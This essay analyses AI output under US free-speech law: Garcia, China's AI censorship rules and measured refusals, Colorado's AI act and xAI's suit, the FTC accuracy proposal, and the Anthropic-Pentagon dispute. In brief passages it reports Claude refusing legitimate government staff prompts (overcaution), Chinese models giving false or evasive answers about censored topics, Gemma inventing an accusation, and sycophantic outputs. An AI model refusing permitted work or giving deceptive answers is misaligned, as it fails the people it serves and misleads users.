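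A bill introduced in Minnesota in March 2026, SF 4114, would put something like the no-speech position into the state constitution by declaring that the right to speak, write and publish "does not apply to artificial intelligence". Barthold points out that a state constitution cannot narrow the federal First Amendment.

### *Garcia* and Justice Barrett's question

One of the first American judges to face the issue was hearing a wrongful-death suit. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot character modelled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued Character Technologies, the company that runs the service, which asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

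In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let claims for negligence and product liability go ahead. She also allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the output. So she doubted the company's own speech claim at an early stage of the case, but she did not adopt the position that AI output isn't speech. Her two decisions are hard to reconcile, because if the output isn't speech, it is unclear what the users have a right to receive. The company was also invoking the rights of users in general against the mother of a user who had died.

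Her doubt came from a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody*. Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to work out which posts those are. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, asked much the same thing, so Volokh counts four justices who have suggested that decisions made by AI may deserve less protection. All four were discussing the removal of posts, not a chatbot's answers.

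Barthold complains that judges have treated Barrett's questions as conclusions. Besides *Garcia*, he lists two other rulings from 2025, both about social media: one by the federal appeals court for the western states and one by a North Carolina court in a case against TikTok. Four justices are not a majority, but their doubts make it risky for an AI company to rest its whole defence on editorial control.

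The parties in *Garcia* settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review what Conway wrote, and a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts. Becca Branum's *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* (2026) reports that similar suits against chatbot companies were still going on in August.

### Who would have to prove they are human

Branum, who works on free expression at CDT, objects to the no-speech position on practical grounds. If the First Amendment protects only words that a person wrote, chose or adopted, someone has to determine which words qualify. A court can examine prompts, drafts and testimony, but a platform sorting millions of posts often has only the text.

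The available tools can't reliably show whether a text is a person's own speech. OpenAI withdrew its AI-text detector in 2023 because it was so inaccurate, and researchers have found that detectors are especially likely to misjudge people writing in a second language. A signed record of a file's history can show that an AI tool was used on it, but not whether anyone endorses what it says. Branum expects institutions to check instead whether a real person controls the account, which is easier to establish. That requires identity documents or biometric scans, and it still doesn't reveal who wrote the text, since a verified person can post machine-written material.

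Such checks put privacy and anonymity at risk. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach might have exposed about 70,000 images of government IDs that users had submitted in age-related appeals. The Supreme Court has long required governments to justify compelled identification, and has called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) it upheld age checks on sexual websites under intermediate scrutiny, treating the burden on adults as incidental. Branum fears that a state could defend human verification on the same grounds once machine text has no protection of its own.

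Some steps in this prediction are doubtful. Salib's version doesn't require sorting posts, because he wants to regulate what a known company's model generates and he treats a text as the user's speech once she adopts it. Branum herself accepts that a law aimed at a known chatbot provider avoids the problem. Courts could also presume that a disputed text is human and make the government prove otherwise. *Paxton* dealt with material that minors have no right to see, which is very different from political posts. And platforms already have reasons to check for real people, such as preventing fraud, so some anonymity may disappear whatever the courts decide.

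Her argument is much stronger against a blanket rule like the Minnesota bill, and it gets stronger as people hand more work to AI agents. She imagines a campaign volunteer who tells an agent to promote a candidate and leaves it running. Weeks later, it posts an argument that no human has read. If a state required a label on machine-made election advocacy but exempted anything a person wrote or adopted, somebody would have to decide whether the volunteer's original instruction counted as adoption. No detector or ID check could settle that question. Branum would have courts ask instead whose rights a particular law burdens and whether the burden is justified.

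### What each claim would stop

A ban on chatbots criticising the government would conflict with all three claims. Readers would lose arguments they wanted to hear, users would lose help in making them, and developers would lose control over what their products say. Only the strictest theories that AI output is not speech, such as that of Atkinson and colleagues, would largely exempt the ban from the First Amendment. Sunstein calls the idea that government may regulate AI speech however it likes "abhorrent".

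The developer's claim fits better than the reader's when the government adds words to an AI's answers instead of removing them. If an official statement had to appear under every answer about immigration, readers would still get everything they got before, so their right to receive information would be an awkward basis for a lawsuit. The developer's claim fits better because *Hurley* and *Moody* both concerned governments that wanted to force someone to carry speech. But as Barthold acknowledges, the law gives the state more room to require plain factual disclosures in commercial settings.

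A Chinese developer with no presence in the United States has no First Amendment rights to assert, so an American who wants to use its model would have to rely on *Lamont*. That case might defeat a law against reading the model's opinions, but it would help less against a law with another justification. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it barred from the American market. American users had objected, but the Court relied on the government's concern about data collection.

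Users have a good claim against a rule that stops people from drafting leaflets or petitions with AI. The claim is weaker for someone who talks to a companion chatbot and never intends to publish anything, though that person is still a reader. None of the claims gives AI companies a general exemption from ordinary law. Sunstein expects that a legislature could ban a language model until it complied with general privacy law, but he does not think a legislature could limit everyone's use of AI to between 9:00 and 9:15 p.m.

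All three claims also need someone willing to bring them to court. A developer knows when an official has asked it to change a model's training, but it may prefer to comply and keep the official's goodwill. Its users have the stronger legal claim but may never find out that anything changed.

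## Laws that tell AI systems what to say

A statute is public, so people can read what it requires and test the models it covers, whereas users may never hear about an official's private request to a developer. China has gone furthest in writing down what AI systems may say. In the United States, free-speech advocates have accused both Colorado and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, of dictating AI outputs, though the two were pushing developers in nearly opposite directions.

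### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Under Article 4, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values". It must not incite subversion or separatism, undermine social stability, or harm "the nation's image".

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains how the Chinese government enforces its rules on what AI systems say. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the agency that also polices social media. Companies completed both steps for 238 services in 2024. They must also use lawful training data, screen outputs for illegal content and retrain models to stop producing it. An American court would very likely treat the registration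 requirement as a prior restraint.

Phrases such as "harming the nation's image" give engineers little guidance, so the Chinese authorities have turned them into tests with numerical thresholds. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the thresholds in a technical document in February 2024, and the national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, keeps the same scheme. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering the listed risks. It needs a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is given in testing. A third bank must have at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. This last rule stops developers from having their models decline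 everything political, because the state wants models to discuss subjects such as Chinese history within its limits.

The Cyberspace Administration checks the results. From April to July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology", and its public report describes what some companies changed. Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for what it collects from the web. Two others, 360 and DeepInsight, improved the software that recognises and blocks politically sensitive content. The pressure therefore affects both what a model learns and what the filter around it blocks.

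Users may get an apology, a vague answer or a false one. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Asked about the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate Liu Xiaobo, a Chinese model described a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Some services also ended conversations and deleted them entirely.

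### Measuring the censorship

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four Chinese and five American, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events the Chinese government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

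When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, meaning that they missed the key facts, but the figure for both Baichuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American range of 6% to 10%.

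A gap between Chinese and American models doesn't by itself show that a government caused it. Chinese models learn partly from a web that has been censored for decades, so a model could lack information about a protest even if no one told its developer to suppress the subject. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. If missing Chinese-language text were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should have done about as well as the American ones in English. Refusals fell, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

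They looked separately at 30 questions on less sensitive topics, which people in China can read about on Baidu, a censored search engine. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on these questions. Weak engineering or Chinese customers' tastes would presumably have affected those answers too.

This second comparison is better evidence against weak engineering than against censored training data, because the most sensitive topics are also the ones that censors removed from the web. However, a model that had never read about a protest would be more likely to guess than to apologise and say it can only provide objective information. Refusals like that usually come from fine-tuning or a filter. *DeepSeek for healthcare* also traces DeepSeek's pro-state bias to fine-tuning. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, and the American company Perplexity has worked to remove the bias from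 the version it uses.

The timing is also consistent with the rules causing refusals. ChatGLM, released before the Measures took effect, refused far less often than the later Chinese models. But it is only one model, and its academic origins might explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish causation. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to how Chinese chatbots behave now. Still, the rules require refusals and the regulator audits for them, so it would be surprising if they had no effect.

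Models can differ politically even when no law tells them what to say. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how favourable each description was. The models differed by region and by the language of the question. American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, though no American law prescribed those values. Chinese models built for the domestic market differed from those built for users abroad. A slant alone is therefore weak evidence of state control, much weaker than refusals concentrated on the topics a government censors elsewhere.

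### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado passed its Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 24-205, in 2024. The act covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It required developers of these systems and businesses that used them to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex or another protected trait.

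If a bank used a language model to read loan applications and recommend which to approve, the developer would have had to give the bank documentation on the model's training data and known risks. It would also have had to tell the state attorney general if it learned that the system had discriminated. If the model marked down applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods for no good reason, reasonable care might have meant retraining it or changing its instructions. The applicant would have received a notice that an AI system was involved, and the decision might have been different. These requirements were not supposed to make a noticeable difference to someone who asked the same model for its view of affirmative action.

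The act's treatment of chatbots mostly supports that reading. It excluded systems that answer questions and make recommendations in ordinary language, unless they played a substantial part in one of the covered decisions. But a chatbot qualified for the exclusion only if it had a use policy against generating discriminatory or harmful content. That condition looks like a rule about speech, even if most companies already had such a policy.

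Musk's company xAI sued over the Colorado AI Act on April 9, 2026. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the act would compel developers to re-engineer their models' outputs to match the state's preferred viewpoints. It also claimed that the act violated due process, equal protection and the limits on a state's power over interstate commerce. The viewpoint claim had some basis, because the act did not count it as discrimination to use a system solely to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the suit on xAI's side, the first time the federal government had moved against a state AI law under a December 2025 presidential order.

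Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung then paused the law at the request of both sides, without deciding whether it was constitutional. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) shows that he was ruling on a joint motion by xAI, the Justice Department and Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, to cancel a scheduling conference, suspend deadlines and put enforcement on hold. The order shields companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, instead reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order, which would suggest that a judge had found the challenge persuasive or at least urgent.

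Weiser had his own reasons to agree, since he was already sceptical of the act and the legislature was trying to amend it. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes his statement in the motion that he did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had written the rules to implement it.

On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced Colorado's 2024 AI act before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and applies only to automated tools used for consequential decisions. It relies instead on notice, record-keeping and human review. These rules give developers much less reason to alter a model, and people applying for a flat or a job mainly get more information and a way to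 reach a human being. The law applies from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described the suit as still pending.

### Decisions and opinions

The best argument for Colorado is that it was regulating decisions rather than speech. The ACLU (2026) makes this argument in a comment to the FTC that also defends developers' speech rights. It accepts that a company makes protected editorial choices when it decides what its chatbot should say about extremism or which sources the chatbot should rely on. Sorting job applicants is different, because discrimination in hiring is illegal conduct whether a manager or a program carries it out.

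The ACLU relies on *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), in which the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from listing job advertisements under separate headings for men and women. The newspaper could still criticize the rule in its own columns. By the same reasoning, a state could bar an AI tool from ranking men above women for a job but could not control what the tool says about feminism.

This distinction works well for a program built to screen tenants but less well for a general-purpose model, because a bank's loan assistant and the chatbot on someone's phone may share the same trained parameters. A developer worried about liability could retrain the model for everyone, which might change how it discusses race or crime, or it could add instructions that apply only when a bank is using the model. No one had to make that choice under the 2024 act, so there is no evidence of how far its effects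 would have spread. The Supreme Court expressed a similar worry in *Smith v. California*, that a seller who fears liability will also withhold lawful material.

Even so, xAI's description of the law seems exaggerated. A court could have struck down the condition on chatbots' use policies, or barred the state from applying the act to general conversation, and still left most of the duty toward borrowers and tenants in place.

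### The FTC and "undisclosed ideological objectives"

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sought to replace differing state AI laws with a single national policy. It directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*). The order named Colorado's act as one that might force models to produce false results. The FTC had 90 days, but it did not publish its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until July 1, and then only as a proposal.

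The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC reasons that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and do what users ask. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal may be deceiving them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes the FTC's example of a company that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it believes are "historical injustices". Ordinary errors would not count as deception, but misleading customers about how often they happen could.

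A developer could respond by removing the steering or by telling users about it. A line in the terms of service, or a notice that later marketing contradicts, might not be enough. Users might instead see a permanent message that the model balances accuracy against some other aim. It is unclear whether a company could satisfy the FTC by saying that its model complies with anti-discrimination law.

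The proposal targeted state law from the start. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies" into advancing the state's ideological objectives. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, notes that Colorado had already repealed that act. But the proposed statement also covers its replacement. The FTC is concerned that a developer might still be liable for its customers' discrimination and would quietly adjust its model to avoid liability. Compliance with state law would be no defence, and federal law would override any state law that required deception.

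### An arbiter of accuracy

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) told the FTC that the policy would have the agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. They argue that fine-tuning depends on so many human judgements that no useful model has an unaltered version the FTC could tell developers to return to. Individual statements can be true or false, but the groups think calling a whole model accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate.

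The groups ask the FTC to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers claim to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Hardly anyone would call that consumer protection. The groups also object to the FTC's examples, "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'", both associated with the left. The White House had already listed ideas it disliked in an order about the government's own purchases of "woke AI", and the groups fear that the FTC would now apply such a list to everyone.

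The FTC has declined to judge the fairness of news coverage before. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) describes a 2004 petition that called Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" deceptive. Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, replied that there was no way to evaluate the petition without evaluating the content of the news. The paper also mentions the *Encyclopedia Americana*, which promised readers freedom from political and religious bias "of any kind". The FTC did pursue encyclopedia publishers, but over their sales practices.

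The FTC would probably answer that it is policing advertising, which gets less protection than other speech. That is fair in some cases. The agency has acted against a company that overstated the accuracy of its AI-text detector and another that said its chatbot could replace a lawyer. If a company published its model's instructions but secretly used different ones, the FTC could prove the lie by comparing the two documents, without making a political judgment.

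A case about "ideological distortion" would be much harder to keep out of politics. If a model said that past housing discrimination explains part of today's racial wealth gap, an official would have to decide whether that was history or ideology before deciding whether the company had deceived anyone. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line "may be difficult to draw". Szóka and colleagues think the Supreme Court already drew it in *Moody*, where the majority wrote that government has no business trying to "un-bias" private expression. This objection seems right for opinions and contested explanations, but much weaker for specific, checkable claims about a product.

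The attempt to override Colorado's law has a separate weakness, because a conflict with federal law is hard to show. The ACLU argues that customers can reasonably expect AI tools to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so a tool that does so deceives nobody. It adds that correcting for bias can make a system more accurate. One LinkedIn algorithm had favoured men because they searched for jobs more aggressively, which reveals little about their qualifications. Rules that equalise results between groups can make some predictions worse, but even then a company could usually comply with both state and federal law by disclosing what it had done. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank generally wary of regulation, also thinks the established forms of implied preemption fit the FTC Act poorly.

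A policy statement does not bind anyone as a statute does, and the FTC would have to persuade a court in a specific case. The comment period closed on July 31, 2026. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal with no effective date, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Companies may adjust their models anyway, because the FTC can open an expensive investigation without winning in court.

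### Imagining your opponents in charge

Advocates of protection often say that people should not give a government a power over speech that they would not trust their opponents to hold. David Inserra applied this argument to Colorado's law in the Cato Institute's release *Cato Expert* (April 22, 2026). He warned that if the law stood, conservative states could pass bills with a different view of "what AI tools should be forbidden from generating".

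Ten weeks later the FTC published nearly the opposite position. A developer's hiring tool might mark down applicants with gaps in their careers, many of them mothers. Under Colorado's original act, correcting this could have been part of reasonable care. Under the FTC's theory, making the same correction without telling employers could be deception. A Democratic state and a Republican administration had each found a reason to supervise the same adjustment, which illustrates the civil-liberties argument well. Public Knowledge and its co-signers argue that after the next change of government, a different FTC could use the same theory against what models say about climate science or vaccine safety.

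The illustration is weakened by the fact that the FTC's power over deceptive practices came from Congress, in 1938, and the White House could have used it even if Colorado had never passed a law. Restraint by one party also does not bind the other. Muris left Fox News alone, and another Republican chairman, Joe Simons, took a similar view in 2020 when Republican lawmakers wanted action against social media companies, but their successors chose differently. The argument therefore supports limits that courts enforce against everyone better than it supports hoping that each side will hold back. It also depends on parties that expect to lose elections, so it would be unlikely to persuade the Chinese government.

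Applied without limits, the argument would rule out most of government. A vindictive official could use the tax office or the police against critics, yet people let their opponents run both, partly because the law limits what those officials may decide. A reasonable test of a rule is therefore how much it leaves to an official's opinion about ideas.

Colorado's core duty does fairly well by that standard. Federal law has banned discrimination in hiring since 1964, under presidents of both parties, and the ban protects men as well as women. To enforce such a duty, officials of either party would have to show that a system had treated applicants unlawfully, which they could do with hiring records. The exemption for diversity and the condition about harmful content do worse, because an official with different politics could interpret them, or a legislature could rewrite them, to favour the other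 side. The FTC's proposal does badly wherever someone must judge what counts as ideological, and China's Article 4 leaves almost everything to the official's judgment.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which have criticized the FTC, think a law could probably require developers to publish their system instructions. This alternative mostly passes the same test. The instructions already exist, so developers would not have to declare an ideology, and officials would only have to check that the published version was the real one. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. Disclosure would reveal a crude instruction like the one behind X's "white genocide" replies, but not a slant that developers had trained into the model through its reviewers' ratings.

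## Government pressure through contracts, threats and punishment

When xAI objected to Colorado's law, it could point to a written text and an effective date. A company may have no such text or date when officials choose which models to buy, warn a developer about its chatbot's answers, or cut off a supplier that refuses a demand. Most of these acts have a lawful explanation, since customers change suppliers and attorneys general investigate businesses. A company that sues therefore has to prove what the officials intended, and the government it is suing may also be its customer and regulator.

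### Buying models

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, agencies may buy a language model only if its developer follows two principles. The model must be "truth-seeking", which covers historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and neutral, which rules out slanting answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order lists systemic racism and unconscious bias as objectionable ideas. A vendor that breaks these terms and does not fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

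The White House budget office's guidance, issued that December, is milder than the order's title suggests. Agencies must ask vendors for their usage policy, documentation on the model, and a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. The order also allows a developer to build in an ideological judgement if users ask for it or can readily find out about it, so disclosure helps a developer comply.

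A government has good reasons to choose what it buys. An agency that answers veterans' questions through a chatbot is speaking for itself, and it may want the chatbot to stick to the official rules on benefits. No developer has a constitutional right to a federal contract. But in *Umbehr* (1996) the Supreme Court held that a government generally may not drop a contractor for its opinions. The contractor in that case hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and had criticised its commissioners.

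A condition on federal contracts could also affect the model everyone else uses, as Colorado's rules for a bank's loan assistant might have. If a developer changed its reviewers' rating standard to win a federal contract, a student asking about housing discrimination might get a different answer too. Training a separate model for the government would avoid this but is expensive.

The closest precedent is a 2013 Supreme Court case about groups that took federal money to fight HIV abroad. Congress had required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and the Court struck down the requirement because it governed what the groups said outside the funded programme. By that reasoning, an agency could specify how its own copy of a model behaves but could not require the company's public chatbot to reflect the agency's views. The "woke AI" order does not openly require this, but its principles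 cover how a developer builds the model, and the public version may come from the same training. A developer that changed both versions to save money would struggle to show that the government had forced it to change the public one.

### Persuasion and threats

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. (Microsoft's Copilot had reportedly declined to rank anyone.) He demanded internal records on how the companies shaped such answers, suggested that they might be violating the state's consumer-protection law, and questioned their legal immunity for other people's content. His theory resembles the FTC's, but the alleged deception in this case was an opinion about presidents.

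Officials may criticise a chatbot as harshly as they like, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) limits their use of threats to suppress speech. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response. The commission had no power to ban a book, but one distributor pulled the listed titles anyway. The publishers sued and won, because the Court looked at how the scheme worked in practice and found that the commission was using threats to censor books.

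In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to pressure on a speaker's business partners. According to the National Rifle Association, New York's chief insurance regulator told executives at Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Courts ask whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's tone, the official's power over the recipient, any mention of consequences, and how the recipient took it.

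By those standards, Bailey's letters look closer to a threat than to criticism. He could enforce the law he cited, and the answers he objected to were opinions about his party's president. His best defence is that he asked only for documents, but that doesn't always work. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting.

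Two later episodes are less clear-cut. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn told Google that its Gemma model had invented a sexual-assault allegation against her, and Google soon withdrew Gemma from one of its web tools. This looks like persuasion, because a single senator cannot fine Google and a false accusation of a crime is a fair complaint. In December dozens of attorneys general from both parties wrote to AI companies, warning that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs might break state law and asking for new safeguards. They had enforcement powers, but their concern was harm to vulnerable users, not political opinion. Barthold considers a chatbot's readiness to contradict its user expressive, and on that view even this letter would raise a First Amendment question.

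Winning such a case is difficult even when the threat is real. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Missouri, with Bailey as its attorney general, accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not adequately linked the removals to the government's pressure or shown that more were coming. Chatbot users would have a harder time still, because they may not know that anything was withheld, while people whose posts are deleted can see that they are gone. The NRA's victory did not bring it damages from the regulator, because an appeals court later held that the law had not been clear enough when she acted and that she was therefore immune.

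### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued, and its dispute with the Pentagon has produced the most detailed public record of government pressure on an AI developer. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out facts the two sides mostly accepted.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov, under a usage policy that was looser than the public's but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

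That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal warfare autonomously, and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

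The two men met on February 24. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. That label lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems, and the Pentagon had never used it against an American company. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it, and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

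Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it. Read literally, this would have applied even to work unrelated to the military, such as an army boot supplier using Claude to answer customers' emails.

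Anthropic received the formal designations, made under two statutes, on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo supporting the decision, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the government's actions meant for them, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

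Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the older statute on March 26. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The Washington court declined to suspend the other designation. Its April order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

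On August 27 Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims, including retaliation. On September 25 the Washington court ruled two to one against the company.

### The security case against Anthropic

The government's central argument is that an army cannot depend on a supplier that can change how its weapons or intelligence tools behave. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon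 that the company did not object to the use.

Anthropic rebutted the memo's most alarming claim by showing that once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government offered no evidence to the contrary in California. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could train the next version to behave differently without telling anyone.

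This narrower worry is reasonable. The military will want newer models, and as the D.C. Circuit majority wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The opinion also notes that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, the ordinary commercial model refused some staff prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

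The same risk exists with every developer, though, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government distinguished Anthropic from other developers on the basis of trust. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. In his post, Hegseth also made the democratic argument that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces operate.

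These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but poor reasons to bar Claude from agencies with no security role or to forbid a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon could switch suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help with the changeover. The government's later conduct also makes its alarm hard to believe, because by April it was discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos, a newer and more powerful model, in cybersecurity.

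### What the two courts decided

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, partly because the statutes differ. The older statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit that description. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that this required no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

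Katsas's interpretation has consequences well beyond the Pentagon's two disputed uses. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, much of the fine-tuning that every developer does might count too. According to EFF, companies make many of their editorial choices during fine-tuning. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in the act beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises a similar concern about uncertainty for other contractors.

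The courts did disagree on the First Amendment. Both accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech and that the government had seriously harmed the company, but they differed over whether the speech had caused the harm. Each relied on the earlier years of cooperation between the company and the government. Katsas, in the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that the cause must have been Anthropic's refusal to accept a term the Pentagon considered essential. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and still won contracts, and the Pentagon acted only after that refusal. Lin reasoned that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that the publicity must have caused the harm because the threats began once newspapers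 had reported the dispute.

Lin had the stronger evidence of motive, although Katsas has a point that the demand for "all lawful uses" was new and that refusing a new demand can change a relationship. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers also said the Pentagon would have feared secret changes to the model whatever its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that signing on February 27 would not have saved the company.

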